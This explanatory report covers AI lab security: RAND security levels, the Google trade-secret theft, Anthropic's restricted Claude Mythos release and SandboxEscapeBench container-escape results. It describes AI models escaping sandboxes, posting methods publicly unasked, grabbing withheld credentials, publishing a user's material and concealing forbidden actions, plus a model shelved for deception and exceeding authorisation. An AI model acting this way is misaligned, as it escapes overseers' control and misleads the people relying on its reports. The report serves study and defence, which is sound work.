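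Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations and built a classifier to detect models trying to escape or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger sandboxes. It searched the records of recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach outside resources. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a compromise of outside systems. Anthropic was still fixing these misconfigurations at the end of August.

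Almost all of this is Anthropic's own account. The company planned an independent review with METR, but it was to cover the July incidents and a separate incident reported in August, not the security hardening that began in April. Some of the admissions are credible because they are embarrassing to the company, but outsiders can't tell from them how many accounts kept their access or how many exceptions the company has made to the block on outbound traffic.

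### Estimates from outside

In February 2024 Ladish guessed that most AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. That would protect them against most opportunistic attackers, but not against even moderately resourced state operations. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4 and some were still at a much lower level.

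In the same talk, Thiergart said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which RAND's SL2 forbids, although she expected the practice to decline. If the practice was common, some of the companies that seemed to be completing SL2 had not met one of its central requirements.

Both speakers knew the companies well, but they presented their estimates as personal judgements, and neither estimate comes from an audit. Thiergart noted that the companies don't state their levels publicly. Both estimates also predate Anthropic's 2026 hardening and OpenAI's repairs after July. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, makes a more limited claim on an undated page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, that current best practice doesn't reach SL5 and probably won't before AI can automate AI research. Thiergart helps lead that task force,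 so her estimate and its page aren't independent.

A proper check would require a standard, and several are being developed. In July 2026, NIST's agenda for a workshop on data-centre security listed a RAND talk on an "SL3 Standard" and one on the SL5 draft (NIST, 2026). NIST has also drafted its own guidance for AI data centres and took comments until September 25. The law firm Wiley says in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* that the guidance may influence federal purchasing rules. An SL3 standard would probably be more useful in the near term than an SL5 standard, because developers might plausibly claim to have reached SL3.

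### What holds developers to their word

Anthropic's early *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported that November that a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety cited the decision among its reasons for calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The change has some merit, because if SL5 is out of reach without government help, a company that promised to pause until it reached SL5 might have to pause indefinitely while others carried on.

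The company has slowed down since, first for the April hardening and later when it delayed training its next model. It evidently doesn't need a binding promise to pause. But these were its own decisions, and without the promise outsiders have less to hold it to when it has more to lose by pausing.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and makes some of developers' promises legally enforceable. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights and how they manage the risk of a model evading oversight during internal use. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and the law protects employees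 who report serious dangers.

The law requires a company to describe its security practices, but it doesn't require those practices to reach SL3 or any other level. A company may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A $1 million fine matters less than the publicity to a company with billions in revenue, but the ban on misleading statements about its framework gives outsiders something specific to pursue.

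The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories with the most capable models to set a security goal that covers at least insiders and outside attackers without state backing, which is roughly RAND's OC3. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. The code is voluntary, but it is a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which binds companies whether they sign or not. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

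Laws and promises work better when outsiders can look inside the company. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, as described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

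Unlike bank examiners, who are backed by a regulator, these assessors are there at the companies' invitation and cannot order changes. They also specialise more in models' behaviour and internals than in whether a spy could steal the weights. Their access should therefore help outsiders learn how well developers limit their models' actions, but claims about SL3 or SL4 may still go largely unchecked.

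### How far a small operator could get

One careful person could meet most of SL1. RAND's list for this level includes prompt software updates, multifactor login, access logs, backups and commercial security products. RAND advises organisations at this level to use existing products because home-made security is more likely to add weaknesses than to remove them. A person can also get the use of a professional data centre by renting a server from a large cloud company. Some items, such as security training for new employees, barely apply to a person working alone.

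SL2 is possible for a small group with money and discipline, but difficult for an individual. Encryption and strong access rules are manageable, but outside security reviews cost money, and one person can't provide the constant availability of qualified staff that RAND asks for. Keeping the model on a home computer also breaks the rule that weights must be stored only on secure servers. SL3 adds continuous monitoring, regular attacks by an elite outside team and a programme for detecting insiders, which puts it beyond nearly all small operators. Small groups do have an advantage in limiting access at this level because they have so few members, while experts disagreed about whether a large company could cut access to a few dozen people.

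An open-weight model needs no protection from theft, so the measures on RAND's lists that are useful to someone running one are those that also restrain an agent: giving each program only the access it needs, keeping software up to date, and logging activity. A hobbyist can do all of these, and can block outbound traffic by default on one machine far more easily than Anthropic could across its clusters. But a hobbyist has no security team to enforce these measures and must remember to apply them.

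Almost none of these legal duties apply to a small operator. SB 53's framework rules cover only developers that have both a very large training run and $500 million in revenue. The EU's rules apply to model suppliers, and under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies someone else's model generally becomes a supplier only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing power as the original training. The security part of the EU code also exempts models less capable than one already available for download. In the United States, the federal review of new frontier models is voluntary and reportedly excludes open-weight models made by American companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). Laws against hacking still apply to someone whose agent breaks into another system, but they don't require that person to sandbox the agent beforehand.

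## The theft of AI trade secrets by a Google engineer

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the computers on which Google trains its AI models. Ding's job gave him access to confidential files about those computers. On RAND's security scale for model weights, only companies at SL3 or above are expected to stop an insider like him. The court records show in unusual detail how Google's defences performed.

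### What Ding took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the trial evidence summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages containing trade secrets to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. Prosecutors said he transferred 1,255 documents in total, an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. They relied on 105 of those documents at trial.

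The trade secrets covered the design of Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. These are used to train models, and the secrets did not include a trained model, so nobody could have used them to run a copy of Gemini.

The jury heard conflicting accounts of how useful the documents were. Prosecutors said they let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that had taken Google over ten years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). An expert witness testified that nobody could replicate Google's system from the documents, though some would be valuable to competitors (Miller, *Google supercomputing tech couldn't be copied using stolen docs, US jury hears*, 2026). Both accounts could be right, since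 documents can spare a competitor years of mistakes without containing everything needed to copy the system.

Ding had a use in mind for the trade secrets. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and in 2023 he founded his own, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

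### What Google noticed

The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes Google's defences. Guards and badge readers controlled access to its buildings. Staff needed two-factor login and a recognised device to reach the network. A data-loss-prevention system monitored and logged certain transfers, and analysts and software looked for suspicious patterns, such as an employee logging in from one place while badging into a building in another. Google also restricted network access for staff travelling in China.

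The same document gives the dates when prosecutors allege Google discovered what Ding was doing. The guilty verdict doesn't confirm each of these dates.

| What happened | When | When Google found out |
|---|---|---|
| Ding uploads more than 1,000 files | May 21, 2022 to May 2, 2023 | About December 29, 2023 |
| He pitches Zhisuan to investors in Beijing | November 24, 2023 | About December 29, 2023 |
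| He uploads more files, this time from China | December 2, 2023 | By December 8, 2023 |
| A colleague scans his badge at Google while he is in China | December 4, 6 and 8, 2023 | About December 29, 2023 |

Google caught the last uploads within six days but took about 19 months to discover the first. Ding told an investigator on December 8 that he had wanted the files as evidence of his work. He signed a statement that he had deleted all the Google information he held, and didn't mention the earlier uploads.

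Google had logs of his network activity, but apparently didn't search them for older transfers until it learned of the Beijing pitch three weeks later. In the meantime, he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. The trial evidence showed that he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, which means he had already signed the statement. A search of the logs on December 8 might have prevented the download.

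A Google security manager testified that the way Ding copied the material got it past the company's internal security systems (Eslinger (2026), in *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told*). But the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Since even this theft continued for almost a year without anyone stopping it, a more careful one could probably have gone on longer.

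The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting the theft. That is fair for the December uploads, but Google had a record of the earlier ones long before anyone there knew about them. Once investigators had a reason to look, the record helped them reconstruct a year of uploads, suspend the engineer's access and retrieve his laptop before his flight.

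### The verdict and the sentence

The jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In June 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft verdict, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

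In August the judge threw out the espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his reasoning that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, or that Ding intended to give the government any secrets. The evidence suggested only that, by late 2023, Ding hoped to make money from them. The ruling supersedes an FBI official's statement, in the Justice Department's January announcement, that Ding had stolen on behalf of China's government. The court found that Ding was an insider acting for himself and not part of a state operation, which makes him an OC3 attacker in RAND's terms.

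On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding has appealed (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

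Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had passed the secrets to anybody, according to The Wire China. The FBI seized his devices and searched his accounts in January 2024, but he had held the files for well over a year by then, and no search can rule out another copy.

### Why a large company has more insiders to worry about

Ding's lawyers argued that the documents weren't trade secrets because Google hadn't taken reasonable steps to protect them. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports their claim that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and that Google's system of confidentiality labels was incoherent. Prosecutors had alleged that Google restricted the secrets to a subset of staff whose jobs related to them. The guilty verdict means the jury thought Google's protection was legally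 reasonable. It doesn't establish how many people could open each file, and reasonable protection for a trade secret may fall far short of what a dangerous AI system needs.

The number of people with access matters because even a small risk per person adds up. Suppose that one in every 10,000 people with access steals something in a given year, a rate made up for illustration. A company that gives 160,000 people access should then expect about 16 thefts a year. With 1,000 people, it has roughly a 10% chance of at least one theft, and with 30 people the chance is about 0.3%.

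Restricting access therefore helps a lot, but companies can't eliminate it. Ding needed information about Google's data centres to do his job, so even a strict system would have let him see some of it, though it might have limited what he could take. He worked mainly on software for graphics processors, but the stolen files included detailed specifications of a different kind of chip, which Google designs itself.

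One conviction can't show how common such thefts are, because courts try only the thieves whom companies catch and report. Ding made his main uploads in 2022 and 2023, and Google may have tightened its controls since then.

### Why know-how is harder to guard than weights

In a July 2026 RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the method RAND had used for model weights to "algorithmic insights", meaning new techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These insights can concern a model's initial training, its later refinement, or ways of running the finished model. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year.

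Ding's files only partly fit this definition, which excludes computing hardware, but they were hard to protect for many of the same reasons. Weights can stay on a few guarded servers, while know-how is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. An insight is harder to protect if it is short, if many staff need it, if it exists in several forms, or if outsiders can infer it from how a product behaves. Even very valuable insights can be short. Someone could leak the idea behind the transformer, the design used in today's language models, in a conversation.

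Limits on the rate of outgoing data, one of the better defences for model weights, therefore do little to protect documents like those Ding took. At ten megabytes a second, his 14,000 pages would take less than two and a half minutes to transfer if each were 100 kilobytes, while two terabytes of weights would take more than two days.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories that RAND used for model weights. Thirty-eight come from the RAND report. The six new ones are former employees, conversations that draw out secrets, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, and tampering with a model's training data so that the model later leaks information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the Ding indictment to illustrate the risk from former employees, although Ding took the files while he still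 worked at Google.

The experts they consulted thought that even amateurs could exploit several of the 44, including exposed passwords, misconfigurations and former employees. These depend mostly on the defender's mistakes. The experts worried most about human contact, especially staff who give something away at a conference or over dinner without realising it is secret. Researchers build careers by discussing their work, so to prevent all such leaks, a company has to change how its researchers behave as well as secure its computers.

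A coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may also reveal a restricted technique to an employee who isn't allowed to see it. A company that gives its AI agents broad access therefore has to treat them as potential insider threats too, and they can read far more files than Ding did.

### Five levels for protecting know-how

The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person access only to the information their work requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five "insight security levels" (ISL1 to ISL5), matched to the same five classes of attacker as the security levels for weights. A company at any level also needs suitable protection for the underlying weights.

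ISL1 adds little to the basic measures for weights. At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with those who need it, and departing staff follow a set exit procedure. ISL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders. It adds formal compartments with lists of authorised members, sensitivity labels on documents, software that monitors staff for unusual behaviour, and a ban on using personal devices for AI research.

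ISL4 affects employees' lives much more than the lower levels do. Two people are needed to open the most sensitive material, encryption separates the compartments, and the company restricts foreign travel and plants false information to trace leaks. At ISL5, employees work on the most protected insights only in isolated, approved facilities, and nobody may belong to more than one of the top compartments. Some staff might live on site.

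According to prosecutors, Google's software monitored data transfers and analysed employees' activity, much like two of the tools in ISL3, but it missed the main theft. If the defence was right about the labels, the software may also have lacked a reliable way to identify the important files. Having the tools on RAND's list is not enough. A company would learn more by having a trusted employee try to take harmless test files and measuring how long it took anyone to notice.

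The levels are based on the judgement of 20 specialists, most of them in security. Only one listed AI research as an area of expertise. They largely agreed about ISL1 and ISL2. At the higher levels, they generally agreed that the measures would be costly but necessary against strong attackers, and disagreed about whether protecting a given secret is worth the disruption. Compartmentalising projects can also make them less safe, because fewer colleagues can see a project and object to it.

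### How a small operator compares

A person working alone has no insiders who could steal secrets. At the hypothetical rate above, a group of five would suffer a theft about once in 2,000 years. Small operators have an advantage on this one risk, and a large company can come close to matching it only by letting very few people see each team's secrets.

A small group's advantage shrinks once a member turns dishonest. Google needed stored logs, door cameras and investigators to work out what Ding had done. A small group rarely has any of these, and its members often share access to everything, so one thief could take it all and the others might never know. A lone operator also can't use two-person approval, and if they misuse a model, they may be the only one in a position to notice.

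Having more people doesn't guarantee better supervision either. The colleague who scanned Ding's badge at his request helped to hide his absence. Colleagues are a useful check only if they are willing to report each other and the company acts on their reports.

Small operators can also gain from a large developer's leaks. Most of them couldn't use plans for a supercomputer, because they don't have thousands of chips. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that techniques for refining or running a finished model often take few resources to apply, and could let a small team, or even one person, get much better performance from a model that anyone can download. Leaking these techniques could make small operators' models more dangerous even if none of the developer's model weights leaked.

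## Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos

A developer can keep a dangerous model's weights to itself and still let selected outsiders use the model. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave only about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, because it considered the model too good at hacking to sell to everyone. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that people outside the access programme had been using the model since the day it was announced.

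### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the model's abilities and safety tests, gives Mythos Preview's hacking ability as the main reason for restricting its release. With little human guidance, the model could find zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers, and could often turn them into working attacks. Software companies want to find and fix such flaws, but criminals could use the same ability to break in. Anthropic expected these capabilities to spread soon, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely, and wanted to give defenders a head start.

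Test results support the claim that the model was unusually strong. It solved all 35 exercises from a set of hacking competitions on each of ten attempts. It was also the first frontier model to complete an outside test that simulated an attack on a company network, which would take an expert over ten hours. However, that network had no active defences, and the model failed on another simulated network built around industrial equipment.

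The outside testing also showed that Mythos Preview was good at escaping sandboxes through known flaws and misconfigurations. In a harder test, however, it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches. This supports the view, suggested by Khlaaf's criticism of OpenAI, that stricter engineering would help a lot. The support is modest because the model's results were still improving when it reached the testers' computing limit, and later models are stronger.

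Sam Altman called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing", according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Altman runs a competitor, but Anthropic does gain publicity from describing a product as too dangerous to sell. Mozilla, however, said it had used the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. By June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026). The model's abilities were evidently real, but how much damage a general release would have done is less clear.

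Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to restrict Claude Mythos Preview, according to the system card. The company judged catastrophic risks from the model to be low under the policy, which would apparently have let it sell the model to anyone.

### The sandbox test

Before the release, Anthropic tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview that its staff were already using. The model controlled a sandboxed computer that was supposed to reach only a few approved services. A simulated user told it to try to escape and message the researcher running the test. It did both, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email.

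The model then posted details of its method on several hard-to-find but public websites. Anthropic described the posts as a "concerning and unasked-for effort" to demonstrate success.

The escape is weak evidence of whether the model would try to get out uninstructed, because it was following instructions. It shows that the model could escape a sandbox that allowed a few connections, an arrangement many developers find convenient. The posts are better evidence of its uninstructed behaviour, because the model publicly disclosed a private test on its own initiative. The email doesn't indicate how quickly an operator would normally learn of an escape, because the model had been asked to send it as part of the test.

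Anthropic concluded that the model had shown a potentially dangerous ability to get around safeguards but had not fully escaped containment. The sandboxed computer was separate from the more heavily protected machines that held the model's weights. The model did not show that it could reach any of the company's internal systems or the weights, which it would need to run independently of Anthropic.

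During ordinary work, other early versions obtained passwords and other credentials that Anthropic had deliberately kept from them, and one published a user's internal technical material against that user's wishes. In fewer than one in 100,000 interactions during internal testing, early versions did something they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide it. Anthropic found no clear case of such concealment in the final version, and said all the severe incidents happened before some of its most effective training.

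Anthropic had anticipated some danger, so for the first time it held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. The model passed, and Anthropic opened access on February 24. A short review is unlikely to catch behaviour this rare. If something happens once in 100,000 interactions, a reviewer who looks at 10,000 of them has about a 10% chance of seeing it.

Anthropic called the final model its best-aligned so far, but also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment risk of any model it had released. It compared the model to a skilled mountain guide, who can put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire skilled guides for harder climbs. Staff likewise gave Mythos Preview more powerful tools and checked on it less often.

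### Who could use Mythos

Anthropic called the partner programme Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic gave access to over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software. The terms restricted them to cybersecurity work.

Anthropic used small classifiers called probes to monitor for misuse. The probes covered three kinds of request: those that are almost never innocent, such as building a computer worm; risky work with some legitimate uses, such as writing exploits; and common tasks, such as searching for vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not block flagged requests, because the partners needed to do much of this work to defend their systems. Containment therefore depended on choosing trustworthy users and responding quickly if one misused the model.

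Access widened over the year, with one abrupt interruption.

| When in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| From June 2 | Mythos Preview | About 150 more, in over 15 countries, once they met security requirements |
| Early June | Mythos 5 | A small group of vetted partners |
| June 12 | Mythos 5 | No customers, after a US government order |
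| After the government's approval | Mythos 5 | A set of US organisations |
| Later in the year | Mythos 5.1 | A small set of vetted organisations |
| By December | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security teams and life scientists |

Ordinary customers got Claude Fable, a line of models with safeguards that block or limit work in risky areas. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, states that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. By December, then, Anthropic had opened its most capable model to the public and was relying on safeguards to restrict some of its abilities.

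Releasing a model with safeguards is weaker containment than withholding it, because someone who gets past the safeguards may gain some of the abilities Anthropic reserves for vetted users. On June 2, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. Ten days later, Fable 5 was already available to hundreds of millions of people. In the weeks before the launch, outside groups and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic still expected someone to find one eventually.

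### Logging users and cutting them off

The interruption in June tested how quickly a developer can withdraw a model. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak of Fable. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

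Nobody could have recalled a downloaded model this way. Someone who has downloaded a model can put a password on their own computer, keep records and delete the file if it proves dangerous, but other people with the same file can ignore these precautions. The developer of a hosted model can impose them on every user, including those who would never adopt them voluntarily.

Under one of those rules, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. It introduced the same period for Fable so that it could study and stop jailbreaks. Many businesses don't want a supplier to store their prompts, so Anthropic is preparing a system that checks prompts and answers stored on the customer's own infrastructure. Until that system is ready, eligible security customers who already had a zero-retention arrangement can keep it for Mythos 5.2. If one of those accounts were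 misused, investigators would have fewer records than Google had when it reconstructed Ding's uploads.

Switching a model off also leaves users with any vulnerability lists or working exploits it has already produced. The June order cut off everyone, including defenders, so a mistaken recall of a hosted model can itself make software less safe. But the operator can reverse such a recall, as Anthropic began to do once the government allowed it.

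### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what people might do with it, whereas OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model itself behaved. OpenAI had planned to add Astra to ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, in October 2026, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception, and it would go beyond what a user had asked without checking back.

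Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). Misleading reports make unauthorised actions harder to catch, because people who give an agent long tasks often rely on its own account of what it did.

OpenAI had released its previous model, GPT-6 Astra, broadly on September 3 despite the model's Critical rating for hacking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. The company was evidently willing to sell a model with dangerous abilities if it trusted the safeguards, but not one that too often exceeded its instructions.

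Shelving a model protects customers and anyone their agents might affect. It does less to reduce risks inside the company, which still has the weights and can keep testing them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were being tested internally. Developers can also intervene before a model is finished. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI held back some large training runs for future versions of Astra and restarted the main one on August 28 under stricter security requirements.

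In both cases the developer ran the tests and decided how much risk was acceptable. Competitors remained free to release something similar. Still, if OpenAI decides not to release a model, millions of people can't use it, while a hobbyist who stops using an open-weight model for the same reasons protects only the people their copy might have affected.

### Partners and contractors as ways in

The unauthorised users of Mythos Preview belonged to a private Discord chat group that collected information about unreleased AI models. Bloomberg published its story on April 21, two weeks after the release, according to The Next Web. The group had been using the model regularly since the release and still had access. It gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are strong evidence that it had access, but much of the rest of the story came from one unnamed person.

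One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the group combined that person's access with information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had separately taken from a second outside company, Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI models.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", but did not name the vendor. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic had no indication that the activity had spread beyond that vendor. The reports describe people using the model on a hosted service, not taking its weights, so Anthropic could still cut them off, although the headline on Quiroz-Gutierrez's article calls the model "leaked".

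Anthropic seems to have been poor at detecting the unauthorised access. Its reference to "a report" suggests that it learned of the problem from outside, and the group's access had by then lasted at least 14 days. The probes may not have helped, because they were designed to flag hacking and the group reportedly avoided using the model for that. Monitoring for dangerous requests can miss unauthorised users who make harmless ones, so developers also need to check who is using each account.

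David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought unauthorised access was "bound to happen". He reasoned that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that if a random online group could get in, China already had. His point about the number of people with access is sound, but his claim about China is a guess. A foreign intelligence service is more capable than a Discord group, but one of this group's members already had legitimate access, which the service would first have to obtain.

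Small risks add up across partners as they do across Google's staff. Suppose each partner independently has a 1% chance per year of letting in an outsider, again a made-up figure. The chance of at least one failure in a year is then about 39% with 50 partners and about 87% with 200, roughly the size of the programme after June. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to eventually need the most advanced tools, and at that scale the same rate would mean thousands of failures a year.

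A developer that wants outside defenders to benefit can't avoid this risk the way a lone operator with no partners can, but it can limit the damage from each failure by restricting what an account can do and checking how people use it. The security requirements for the June partners were a step toward this. Anthropic was slower to set rules for using the models safely, and at the end of August it was still writing them for partners with access to Mythos 5. That model runs without cyber safeguards, and the UK AI Security Institute had seen it take unauthorised actions online in a test.

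## SandboxEscapeBench and escape from containers

Once a model is running commands, confining it depends on the sandbox, not on vetting customers. An agent's sandbox is often a container. In March 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, and a researcher at the University of Oxford published SandboxEscapeBench, which measures how well models can break out of containers.

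### Containers and virtual machines

A container is a set of programs that the operating system separates from the rest of the computer. The programs inside have their own view of files and running processes, but they share the host computer's kernel. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer. The one Anthropic uses for Claude Cowork has its own kernel, file system and process table, according to Forkast. A program in a container may be able to reach the host through a flaw in the shared kernel, while a program in a virtual machine has to get past the hypervisor, the software that divides the hardware between virtual machines.

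Containers are popular because they are fast and run most existing software unchanged. Much open-source agent software and many tools that developers run on their own computers rely on containers made with a program called Docker, according to *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), which introduced SandboxEscapeBench. The largest companies serving models to customers typically use something stronger, such as a stripped-down virtual machine or gVisor, which puts a second kernel between the container and the host's kernel.

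One company may use several sandbox designs. According to Willison (2026), a blog post on Anthropic's sandboxes, the Claude.ai website uses gVisor. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, uses a lighter operating-system sandbox when it runs on a user's own computer. The stakes have risen as agents have gained more access. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

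Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says a standard container is generally not a strong enough barrier by itself. It recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it to restrict the program further.

### How the benchmark works

Each of the 18 scenarios puts a container with a deliberate weakness inside a virtual machine. A file outside the container holds a short text, and the model succeeds if it returns that text exactly. The virtual machine has no known vulnerabilities, so a model that escapes the container should still be isolated from real systems.

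Four scenarios concern orchestration, the software that manages containers across many machines. Eight concern the runtime, which starts and runs each container, and six concern the kernel. A security expert graded each scenario from 1 to 5 by how long a professional who knew the field would need to complete it. Level 1 scenarios should take under 10 minutes and level 5 scenarios one to two hours. Two more experts graded them independently, and no two experts differed by more than two levels on any scenario.

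The model gets a command line inside the container and a network connection, but no search tool. Its instructions are to escape. They describe the task as legitimate security research and don't reveal the weakness. Nobody monitors the model or tries to stop it. In the original study, each model had five attempts at each scenario, or 90 in all, with up to 2.5 million tokens (nearly two million words) per attempt.

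### Success rates

Marchand and colleagues later added newer models, which they gave up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded for ten of the 13 models.

| Model | Token limit | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5 million | 80 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 47 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
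| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 67 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 87 | 73 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 100 | 100 | 41 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100 | 100 | 41 | 0 | 14 | 52 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 100 | 87 | 66 | 0 | 47 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 100 | 100 | 69 | 0 | 33 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 100 | 100 | 71 | 0 | 47 | 68 |
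| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 100 | 100 | 86 | 30 | 87 | 84 |

GPT-5's results split more sharply by type of weakness than by difficulty level. Eight of the scenarios, including all six at levels 1 and 2, depend on settings that give the container too much access, and GPT-5 escaped in 39 of its 40 attempts at these. The other ten each depend on a known flaw in unpatched software, and it escaped through only one of those flaws. At level 3, it nearly always escaped from three of the seven scenarios and never from the other four, so its 41% success rate there doesn't mean that it could escape from any level 3 container within a few tries.

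Five attempts per scenario is a small sample, so a model that fails all five could still have a true success rate as high as 43%. The paper also reports Opus 4.5's results inconsistently. It gives overall rates of 49%, 52% and 56% in different places, and its text reports no success at level 5 although the full results show some.

The scores reflect willingness and persistence as well as skill. GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-5, and Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 also refused four of the 18 tasks at first and stopped early in 92% of its failed attempts, whereas Opus 4.5 never did. A tendency to stop helps with containment, but an operator can't rely on it, particularly if someone has retrained an open-weight model to refuse less.

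### Budgets, hints and cost

Across all the scenarios, the models' success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of their token budget, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of percentage points. On a single scenario, success could rise much more suddenly. A model that fails with 100,000 tokens may therefore succeed with a million, and an operator who tests a sandbox on a small budget may overestimate its strength.

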